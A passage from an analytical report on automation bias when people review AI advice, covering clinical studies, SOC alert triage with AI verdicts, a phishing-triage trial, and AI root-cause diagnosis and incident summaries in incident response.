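A language model can argue persuasively that a code change is safe without having examined the function that makes it unsafe. Training in AI does not necessarily protect people from such bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's advice to one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician, even though only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

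However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, not fluent advice with plain advice, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse but found no study that tested this directly.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that explanations are not a reliable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

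### Who answers for the mistake

Accountability can encourage reviewers to accept advice if they have to justify only their disagreements, as the management workers in Lee and colleagues' interviews did. A similar imbalance favors omission errors. Kahn and colleagues note a consistent finding in psychology that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An analyst who isolates the payroll server by mistake will have to explain herself that afternoon. If she closes an alert that the tool labeled benign and it turns out to be an intrusion, months may pass before anyone finds out, and she can then blame the tool.

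Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody feels it. An engineer may expect the reviewer to check the AI's code, while the reviewer expects the automated tests to catch any errors, and whoever wrote the tests expected a person to read the code. This is a plausible account of how teams fail, but the recent experiments gave each participant one piece of advice to judge alone, so they can't measure how common it is.

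Small payments don't seem to make up for a lack of responsibility. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best.

### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Some of this research may exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. They counted nine studies of explainable AI that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts tasks that did not match their jobs. Three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on familiar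 tasks.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. It rests on 13 studies at most, and the subtotals for the nine add up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche also arrived at their explanation after seeing the results. They acknowledge that task difficulty could also be the cause, since most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, which is harder than judging present facts.

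A study by Kahn and colleagues partly supports this. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

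In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because many of the trials had correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' model estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

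The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They are also students, so the result is weak evidence about experienced officers.

Results from medicine are harder to reconcile with the idea that professionals are largely immune to wrong advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians read about the kind of patient they routinely treat. They made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw wrong AI predictions.

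*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms. The supposed AI gave the right category for the first ten images and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI.

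Expertise therefore seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. Ziadeh and Knoche may still be right that having a stake in the outcome matters, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers in these experiments. Professionals might check more carefully in real work, or they might have less time to check.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust a tool too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

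In their own experiment, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, much more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the problem. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the advice.

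*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of what can be lost through under-reliance. The study randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. On its own, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access may have dismissed good answers, but they may also have asked questions that produced worse ones.

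General suspicion of AI is not a good solution. Among the participants in *Bias in the Loop* who had answered an earlier survey on attitudes to AI, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But they also rejected more correct figures, and more than half the suggestions they saw were wrong. If a triage tool is right 97% of the time, an equally sceptical analyst could easily do more harm by rejecting correct verdicts than good by catching wrong ones.

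### What this predicts for technical reviewers

Code reviewers probably catch a misspelled variable or a reference to a nonexistent library more often than code that runs without errors but applies the wrong rule. For example, an AI-written function might pass every test but give refunds to customers whose contracts exclude them. The reviewer can find this mistake only if she knows the contract terms.

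Seniority therefore offers limited protection. When an engineer with 20 years in networking approves a change to a payroll system, she may have no more relevant knowledge than a paid online worker. The studies that Ziadeh and Knoche found reassuring involved experts doing tasks from their own field, but technical staff often have to approve work outside theirs.

In alert triage, the risk of accepting a wrong verdict is probably highest when the tool has been right for months, the verdict is "benign" and the evidence is in a different console. Each of these conditions makes checking less rewarding or harder. A new analyst on a night shift would be more at risk than an experienced colleague.

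Urgency may affect the size of errors more than their frequency. The pathologists moved from right to wrong in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without a ten-second limit, but their average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under the limit. With so few cases, this is only a hint about what might happen during an incident.

These effects are unlikely to be the same size in technical teams. The findings on typing effort, small bonuses and attitudes to AI come from online workers who saw ten tables, and Beck and colleagues warn that experts may behave differently. An engineer has a reputation to protect and uses the same tool for months, during which she may learn its weaknesses or get used to it being right.

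The medical studies are a closer match because the participants were doing the kind of work they do in their jobs. But the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had everything they needed for a diagnosis in the case file, and they still made the wrong treatment decision half the time when the AI misled them. A SOC analyst often has to search several systems for the evidence that would contradict a verdict, and may not know it exists.

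## Alert triage: verdicts and closed tickets

An alert begins when a detection rule matches something in an organisation's records, such as a login, a web request or an email an employee has reported. The SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation, stores the alert and adds it to a queue. A first-line (tier 1) analyst gathers context, then closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague.

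Most alerts are harmless. Often the rule has worked as intended but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call this a "benign trigger" in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, and point out that a closed alert may get no further review. If an analyst escalates a harmless alert, a colleague loses some time but will probably find the mistake, whereas if she closes a real one, the attack continues and nobody has a reason to reopen the ticket.

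Analysts spend most of their triage time gathering context. For an alert about traffic to a suspicious outside address, an analyst at the university SOC checks the address with several reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up that machine's network registration and then finds its owner. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly scattered data at a multinational company, where staff moved between several platforms to finish a single task.

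An AI verdict can enter this path at several points. Some systems put the alerts they classify as malicious first in the queue. Others, like the Companion at the university SOC, include a verdict in the report they draft for the analyst. A system can also close alerts itself. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which imitates how analysts handled earlier alerts and closes new alerts it classifies as benign.

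### What analysts kept and what they changed

The university field study by Banstola and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of what analysts do with a draft. Six analysts worked on its 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. Each draft contained an account of the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action.

Analysts kept at least some of the draft's content on 98 tickets (91%) and used the text essentially unchanged on 35 of them. They kept the verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and the recommended action on 74 (69%). So the Companion's account of the evidence reached the final report much more often than its verdict or recommended action did. This fits the preferences reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, where most of the 25 SOC staff valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but most also rejected them for core decisions such as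 detection and incident analysis.

On 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action and filed the report with no action, often leaving the rest of the draft almost unchanged. On two of these tickets, someone had already done what the Companion recommended. The researchers found no ticket on which an analyst added an action or chose a stronger one.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. Most of these tickets involved a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students running their own devices on the university's network. The analysts knew how common such student use was, but the Companion had no tool for finding this out.

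The analysts were probably right about most of these tunnels. Students often set up tunnels, but that doesn't show who set up a particular one. If the report leaves out both the doubt and the reason for dismissing it, a later reader can't tell that the analyst settled the case from general knowledge of the network.

On seven tickets the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The Companion made a clear error on only one of these. The alert had cited a known malware file as background, and the draft described the file as if it had been found on the machine. The other six were judgement calls. In four, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the question was whether a blocked attempt from an address with a clean reputation should count as malicious.

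### All 38 benign verdicts stood

The overall agreement rate of 67% hides a large difference between kinds of verdict. Banstola and colleagues recorded only two tickets on which the analyst's verdict was more severe than the Companion's. Of the 40 drafts with an uncertain verdict, analysts closed 26 as benign and left 12 as uncertain, so the remaining two must have become malicious. Those two account for both of the more severe verdicts, which means that no analyst raised a benign one. The study's other totals fill in the rest of the table:

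| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 of the 70 uncertain or malicious verdicts, 34 of them to a milder verdict. Recommended actions show a similar pattern. Analysts kept the recommendation on 74 tickets, but 38 of those had benign drafts, which recommended no action and so left nothing to remove. On the 70 tickets with uncertain or malicious drafts, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half.

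The analysts were not simply approving every verdict, since they changed half of the more alarming ones. But in these tickets, almost all of their changes removed alarms they considered unnecessary, and they never changed a benign verdict to anything else.

All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, or some may have been wrong and the analysts missed them. The study can't distinguish between these because nobody independently established what had happened in each case, and the analysts had read the draft before reaching their own verdicts. The number of tickets is also small. If one benign verdict in 50 were wrong, a set of 38 would still contain no errors about 46% of the time. To learn more, somebody would have to investigate a larger set of benign cases without seeing the drafts. Banstola and colleagues similarly suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets.

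Some evidence suggests that the analysts were alert to mistakes. They added their own screenshots to 51 reports. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from, and it turned out the Companion had invented it. But this error and the one about the malware file both made a case look more suspicious than the evidence did, so we can't tell from them whether an analyst would have noticed a record missing from a reassuring draft.

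The study covers a single site, and analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so they may have avoided the unusual ones. The researchers also built the tool they evaluated. They acknowledge the risk of bias and used logs and filed reports to limit it.

### Evidence that an analyst can check

At first the Companion gave its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which defeated the purpose of the tool. The first ticket with screenshots appeared on 28 May 2026. The software had opened the web page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot of it to the draft.

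Analysts put three tickets through the Companion in the four weeks before the change and 105 in the two months after it. The median similarity between draft and final report rose from 50%, the level expected when analysts ignore the draft, to 96.7%. After the change, 90% of the reports included at least some of the Companion's screenshots.

A language model can falsely state that a reputation service has flagged an address, and an analyst cannot tell without repeating the lookup. The Companion's model could only produce text, and separate software took screenshots directly from the source, so an analyst could check the claim by looking at the screenshot. Banstola and colleagues believe this mattered more for adoption than the accuracy of the analysis, which had not changed.

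The earlier period had only three tickets, so the comparison is just descriptive, as the researchers say. It also measures how much analysts used the drafts, and they could use a wrong draft as readily as a correct one. But the mechanism makes sense, because the new feature made checking easier, and the effort of checking is one reason people accept wrong advice.

A screenshot proves that a lookup took place and shows what came back, but it can't show that the Companion looked in the right place. In one case, an analyst could tell from a screenshot that a search had returned nothing because the Companion had searched only one kind of log, and told it so. A less experienced analyst might have taken the empty result as a sign that nothing had happened.

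### When an empty search looks like good news

AI systems make the same mistake. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs from a recorded attack through a working SIEM and gave five common AI agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The agents had to decide what to search for. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. One of the designs alternates between reasoning and searching, as the Companion does. It dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as support for closing the alert, though it may only mean that they searched the wrong log or the wrong hour. Four of the five designs also retrieved less evidence before a dismissal than before an escalation, although nobody else will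 check a dismissal.

Having an agent review its own conclusions made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 but introduced 132 errors.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system with a stricter rule for closing alerts. It closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closure, and it records an empty search as a gap. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but nearly all the alerts it sent were real attacks.

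The improvement looks less impressive because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in this sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed fewer attacks than AIDA and raised no false alarms. AIDA also did well on a second recorded attack, missing one of 20 attack alerts, but that test was small. All the main results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

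The stricter rule for closure is still a good idea, and it may not need three agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, though it raised more false alarms.

Miss rates vary so much between systems and tests that a team can't assume a figure for its own tool. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real incidents but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases.

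### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) included wrong benign verdicts on emails that employees had reported as suspicious, which is necessary to test whether reviewers catch them. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested, so the company had an interest in the outcome, but the paper also reports results that are unfavourable to the product.

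The trial recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. It assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and had no help from AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue.
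- The "Blind" group (59 people) had the same order as the Aware group, but nobody told them that an agent had chosen it or what its verdicts were.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly. To study mistakes, Bono changed some of its verdicts and attached explanations that fitted the wrong answer. Each analyst's queue contained one planted false negative, a malicious email marked as harmless, and one planted false positive. The Aware group's instructions said that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were correct.

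Analysts in the Aware group missed 46% of the planted false negatives, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. On the planted false positives, the Aware group wrongly called the email malicious 54% of the time and the control group 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was right, the Aware group recognised 86% of harmless emails, compared with 65% for the control group.

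Bono concludes from this that analysts don't accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which supports that conclusion. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because it had about 50 people in each group and one planted false positive per person.

The difference on false negatives is large enough to take seriously, even though it rests on small numbers, roughly 26 of 56 people in one group and 9 of 52 in the other. It is more striking because the payment scheme gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they had a good reason to look for phishing that the agent had missed.

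It is less clear that the verdict alone caused the difference. In the Aware group, the planted false negative always came after the first five emails, in a long run of harmless ones, while the control group saw its emails in random order. Some analysts may have paid less attention late in the queue, regardless of the email's label. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its results could help separate the two causes, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed these emails.

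### Should benign verdicts close without review?

According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent in its product closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. Bono supports this arrangement. He argues that analysts gain little from looking at emails the agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with the agent.

His productivity figures depend heavily on this arrangement. Aware analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, but that figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and analysts who never open the emails it clears. About 83% of the gain came from skipping those emails, and the rest from seeing the verdicts and explanations.

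Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 of them are malicious, about the same proportion as in Bono's collection. The agent flags 80% of the malicious emails (its recall), and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious (its precision). Bono writes that these figures are close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The agent then flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious and 24 are harmless, and misses 24 malicious emails among the 880 it doesn't flag.

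We can estimate what happens to those 880 from the trial's rates. Analysts who saw the verdict caught 54% of the agent's misses and raised a false alarm on 14% of the harmless emails. Analysts who didn't see it caught 83% of the misses and raised a false alarm on 35% of the harmless emails.

| What happens to the 880 unflagged emails | Malicious emails caught, out of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
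|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review them with the verdict shown | about 13 | about 120 | about 26 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | about 20 | about 300 | about 35 hours |
| The agent closes them automatically | 0 | 0 | none |

The times assume 1.8 minutes per harmless email with the verdict and 2.4 minutes without it. Bono's table labels them as seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes, because the same table gives about 50 for the whole queue and nobody could examine 25 emails and their attachments in 50 seconds.

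Even with the verdict on screen, analysts would catch more than half of the phishing emails that automatic closure would miss, and they catch most of them when the verdict is hidden. These numbers don't support the claim that review adds little. Analysts agree with the agent's benign verdicts partly because they have seen them, so their agreement is as much a reason to hide the verdict as to remove the analyst.

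Both estimates of what analysts would catch are probably too high. A fifth of the emails in the trial were malicious, but fewer than 3% of the 880 unflagged emails would be, and people find it harder to stay attentive when there is so little to find. The 13 is also subject to chance, and given the size of the Aware group, it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 16.

**Automatic closure** saves a lot of time. With an agent of this accuracy, Bono estimates that analysts who see only the flagged emails find 70% of all the malicious ones, compared with 79% for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the example, those analysts would find 84 malicious emails in five or six hours, while unaided analysts would find 95 but need about 39 hours to go through all 1,000 emails.

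Automatic closure also avoids the false alarms. Each false alarm may lead to a needless investigation or the removal of an email that somebody needed, and many of them together can hide real attacks. *CORTEX* cites the breach at the retailer Target as an example of this danger, because security products had raised alerts about the attack. Another advantage, if a team chooses automatic closure knowingly, is that nobody believes a person has checked the closed cases. However, all 24 missed emails stay closed unless something else reveals them.

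**Review with the verdict shown** is the middle option, with fewer false alarms than unaided review and some protection against the agent's mistakes. It takes about two hours of work for each additional phishing email found, which may be worthwhile for an organisation that attackers target heavily. Its weakness is that it looks like a full human check but would let through 11 of the 24 misses, each closed under an analyst's name.

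**Review without the verdict** finds the most phishing and gives the team an independent judgement to compare with the agent's. It also produces 300 false alarms, two and a half times as many as review with the verdict shown. A team with enough analysts to review every email this way would have little reason to buy a triage agent, so it makes more sense for a sample or for the kinds of email that could do the most damage. The team would also need to mix the cleared emails with others, because analysts who know that the agent has cleared a whole batch know its verdict on every email in it.

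For ordinary reported emails, automatic closure can be a sensible choice. The person who reported the message may well not have fallen for it, and a team may decide that 35 hours is too long to spend finding 20 more malicious emails. But the team is then deciding how many missed attacks to accept, and that depends on the agent's miss rate in its organisation. Microsoft's public claims are little help in estimating that rate. They say the agent typically clears over 95% of submissions, but if 12% of submissions were malicious, as in the example, an agent that cleared 95% would have to clear more than half of the malicious ones.

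The product's own statistics may not show the problem either. Microsoft lists daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity among the figures on the agent's performance page, but doesn't mention a miss rate. Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts on reported emails, and it can apply those corrections to similar emails later. But if they open only the emails it flags, nearly all their corrections will concern false alarms. The agent would then learn to flag fewer emails, with hardly any examples of what it had missed.

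The case for automatic closure is weaker for other alerts. Microsoft is extending the same agent, in preview, to alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, including possible log tampering and accounts that attackers have taken over by trying common passwords. A mistaken closure could leave an intruder inside the network, and Bono's trial tested only emails. Administrators can switch each type of alert on or off, so a team could let the agent close reported emails and keep compromised accounts for its analysts.

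## Incident response: diagnosis, containment and the written account

When an analyst escalates an alert or a service starts failing for customers, the team has to find the cause, stop the damage and write down what happened. AI systems can now supply a likely cause, a recommended action and a draft of the report. The team often discovers that a suggested cause is wrong when the fix doesn't work, but a mistake in the report may never be noticed because most readers have nothing to compare it with.

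### A suggested cause directs the search

A Meta employee exposed data in March by following an AI agent's advice. Meta also runs Diviner, a system that investigates failures in its infrastructure. It suggests causes but can't fix anything. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring type of incident in which servers suddenly reject requests and their processes keep crashing. The cause may be a failure in another service, a surge of test traffic, a configuration change or requests in an incompatible format. Checking each possibility requires different evidence and often a different expert.

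Suppose an AI system attributes a failure to a configuration change. The engineer opens the change log, finds a change from shortly before the failure and reverses it. At a large company, she would nearly always find one. Meanwhile, nobody has looked at the traffic records or called the person who understands them. The engineer made every decision herself, but the AI's suggestion determined what she read and which explanations she never considered.

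If an engineer reverses the change she suspects and the service still fails, she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The team has lost time but can start again. But some remedies hide a wrong diagnosis. Restarting a server that leaks memory stops the crashes for a while, whatever the team believes caused them. In a security incident, the team may reset a stolen password and close the case while the intruder uses another way in. An analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* feared that wrong advice could end up "leaving attackers active in the network".

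### How often the suggested cause is right

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta could score, and it pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause most often in infrastructure, hardware and network failures (55%) and least often in failures caused by experiment rollouts (25%). An AI judge did the scoring, and two experts checked a sample.

*KRCA* (2026) reports a much higher figure for a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. According to the company's records, the system was right in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. But an answer counted as right if it named the correct service and type of failure, which is easier than finding the specific mechanism. Both companies were also assessing their own systems.

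An engineer who checks the evidence may not spot a wrong diagnosis, because the records may be genuine and the individual claims accurate even when the report misses the cause. Diviner links its claims to records, and its average score for how well the evidence supported them was 80%, far above its rate of exact diagnoses. In incidents involving the publication of AI models, it scored 72% for support but found the exact cause in only 38%.

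A diagnosis can also seem right because it describes the symptoms well. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a file upload failure in which a language model correctly named the affected component but blamed a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because it shared many words with the correct one, and a tired engineer might make a similar mistake.

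A question that assumes an incident occurred can mislead an AI system. In a test by Causely, a company that sells diagnostic software, someone asked OpenAI's Codex for the cause of an incident that had not happened. Codex connected some errors in a shop's checkout logs to the restart of another component 74 minutes earlier (*Causely*, 2026). The company has an interest in showing that such agents need its product, so the test is only an illustration. But engineers do ask what caused an incident before anyone has established that there was one.

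Diviner may still save a lot of time. Where engineers had given it diagnostic procedures for their own services, incidents in which people used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. Without them, the reduction was 0 to 10%. These figures come from comparing past incidents, not from an experiment, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in staffing or incident type may explain part of the gap.

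A tool can also save time on average and still make some incidents take longer. Suppose a useful lead saves 20 minutes, a useless one wastes 10, and 60% of leads are useful. The average saving is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 minutes per incident, but four incidents in ten take longer than they would have without the tool. Diviner may waste less time than this example suggests, because it can return a partial answer that lists what it couldn't establish, so the engineer knows to keep looking.

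### What on-call engineers do with a diagnosis

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that research on AI diagnosis mostly reports the accuracy or efficiency of the final answer. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) also asked engineers how they used the answers. Their assistant, also called ARGUS, investigates failures in Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines) and posts its findings in the team's chat channel. The researchers created ten faults in a test system, and ARGUS named the right cause each time, although the final scoring rated two diagnoses as only partly correct. The researchers then showed some of the reports to six on-call engineers at one company.

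All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six were sceptical of the recommended fixes. One said that without the fixes, "I would fully trust it". They were right to be careful, since in one report ARGUS proposed searching Amazon's image registry for a software image that came from Docker Hub, a different registry. But an engineer who questions only the fix is still choosing among fixes for the problem the AI identified.

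One engineer recalled a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the system couldn't download an image. A clean-up rule in Amazon's registry had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to Amazon's systems, and the engineer could not tell from the report that it was incomplete. Another participant described skipping the usual Kubernetes check and going straight to Amazon's console once a report had named a missing image. The shortcut was probably sensible, but if the report had been wrong, the skipped check might have revealed the error.

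The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes problems. So it saved the most time where they knew least and were least able to notice a mistake. An engineer with three months at the company said one report explained an unfamiliar system well enough to identify the next step.

The reports also carried a confidence label. Two engineers found it useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One of those three warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". The label depended on how many of ARGUS's data requests had succeeded and how many kinds of background material it had found. It therefore measured how smoothly ARGUS had gathered evidence, but some engineers wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct. Under the published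 rule, both of the partly correct diagnoses qualified for "Very High" confidence, and three fully correct ones qualified only for "High".

This was a small study at a single company, and the researchers didn't watch the engineers during live incidents. But it fits the earlier evidence that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before they have formed a view. Meta now starts some Diviner investigations before a problem is serious enough to open an incident, which gives the system a median head start of about half an hour. An engineer may then find an explanation waiting when she joins, which saves time but makes her less likely to think of a different one first.

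### Containment under time pressure

Suppose a tool recommends isolating a laptop that may be spreading malware. If the analyst investigates first and the attack is real, the malware spreads in the meantime. The recommended action therefore becomes the default, even if no policy makes it one.

Fear of blame may add to the pressure. It usually encourages analysts to close doubtful alerts, but a recommendation to contain an attack could reverse this, because an analyst who wrongly declines it has overruled a written warning. This is a guess about incentives, but participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* did say that time pressure and heavy workloads encourage analysts to accept AI outputs as a shortcut, and a few admitted that they didn't always check them.

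*Why judgment is emerging as cybersecurity's defining skill*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, describes a recommendation that looked reasonable but would have done serious harm. Dimitrios Bougioukas, who wrote it, runs training at the security company Hack The Box and therefore has a commercial interest in the value of human skill. He doesn't name the organisation involved, so readers can't verify the story.

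In his example, a service account was logging in far more often than usual, from an unfamiliar machine and at an unusual hour, 3 a.m. These observations led to a recommendation to disable the account until someone had investigated. They were accurate, and together they could easily indicate that an attacker had stolen the account's credentials.

An experienced analyst looked further back and found the same surge from the same machine at the same hour every quarter, when the company closed its books. Disabling the account would have stopped financial settlement partway through, and staff would have spent days reconciling the records by hand.

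Some of what the analyst knew was already in the logs. If the tool had defined normal behaviour from the previous 30 days, for instance, it would have missed the last quarterly close, about 90 days earlier. A longer period might have prevented the bad recommendation. But somebody still had to know about the settlement process to understand what the account did for the business and how much an interruption would cost, because that information was not in the login history.

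The pattern didn't prove the activity was harmless either, since an attacker could have been using the account on the same night. A call to whoever was running the settlement could have helped answer the question while the account stayed active. An analyst with two minutes and no access to older logs would probably have approved the recommendation, and the record would have shown a human decision.

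### Should containment happen automatically?

The 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* disagreed about automated response. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", the analyst said, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another considered automated action too risky. Security chiefs said automation was essential because their systems produce billions of alerts a day.

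The researchers distinguished claims based on use from claims about what people expected, but they marked a finding as based on experience if even one participant had experienced it. The conference's reviewers warned that this could make a finding look better supported than it was. The table below therefore classifies each speaker's claim separately, based on how the speaker described it.

| Claim | Speaker | Basis |
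|---|---|---|
| Delay is riskier than wrongly locking an account | Analyst | Expectation |
| Automated action is too risky | Analyst | Expectation |
| The volume of alerts makes automation essential | Security chiefs | Experience of the volume, but expectation about the remedy |
| A language model can automate parts of incident response | Security chief at a company with over 150,000 employees | Use, with alert triage as the example |
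| A model mistook nightly backups for data theft | SOC manager | Use |
| A wrong containment action could isolate a critical server | The same SOC manager | Expectation |
| People will gradually stop reviewing the model's decisions | The same SOC manager | Expectation |

Neither analyst argued from experience of letting a language model lock accounts, and they may have been picturing different accounts. Locking an ordinary employee out overnight is usually a nuisance that an administrator can fix in the morning, but unlocking the settlement account then would not restore the interrupted run. A general rule for "accounts" would miss this difference, so teams sort actions by how reversible they are and how much of the organisation they would affect.

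The security chiefs' argument about volume is a good reason to automate something, but it doesn't establish that containment should be automatic. Most alerts never require containment, so a company could automate much of its triage and still have people decide which accounts to disable. The one deployed example, a tool that triages "impossible traveller" alerts, supports this more limited conclusion. These alerts appear when the same account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The tool's use provides little evidence about whether a model should then lock the account.

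The backup example shows how an error that is tolerable in triage could become serious in containment. The manager said the model kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night, which were the company's scheduled backups. An analyst who recognises them loses a few minutes, but if the model could isolate machines by itself, it might have stopped the backups. Most participants wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense if someone checks before anything happens, but otherwise each false positive could interrupt legitimate work.

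### What summaries leave out and get wrong

After an incident, managers, auditors and lawyers usually read a summary rather than the logs. Customers and regulators may learn even less. If the summary wrongly lists a weakness as fixed, nobody has a reason to assign someone to fix it.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied AI summaries of security incidents with 18 security analysts at Google. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, summarised 50 real incidents from their tickets. The incidents dated from 2022 and 2023 and covered cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Analysts then read the ticket and compared the AI's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

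In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times (61%) and the AI's 83 times (39%). They cited missing details in the AI summary in 35% of comparisons and factual problems in 42%. Several analysts often judged the same incident, so the share of the 50 summaries that contained errors may differ from 42%. Analysts also gave their reasons in their own words and weren't asked to list every mistake, so they may have left some out.

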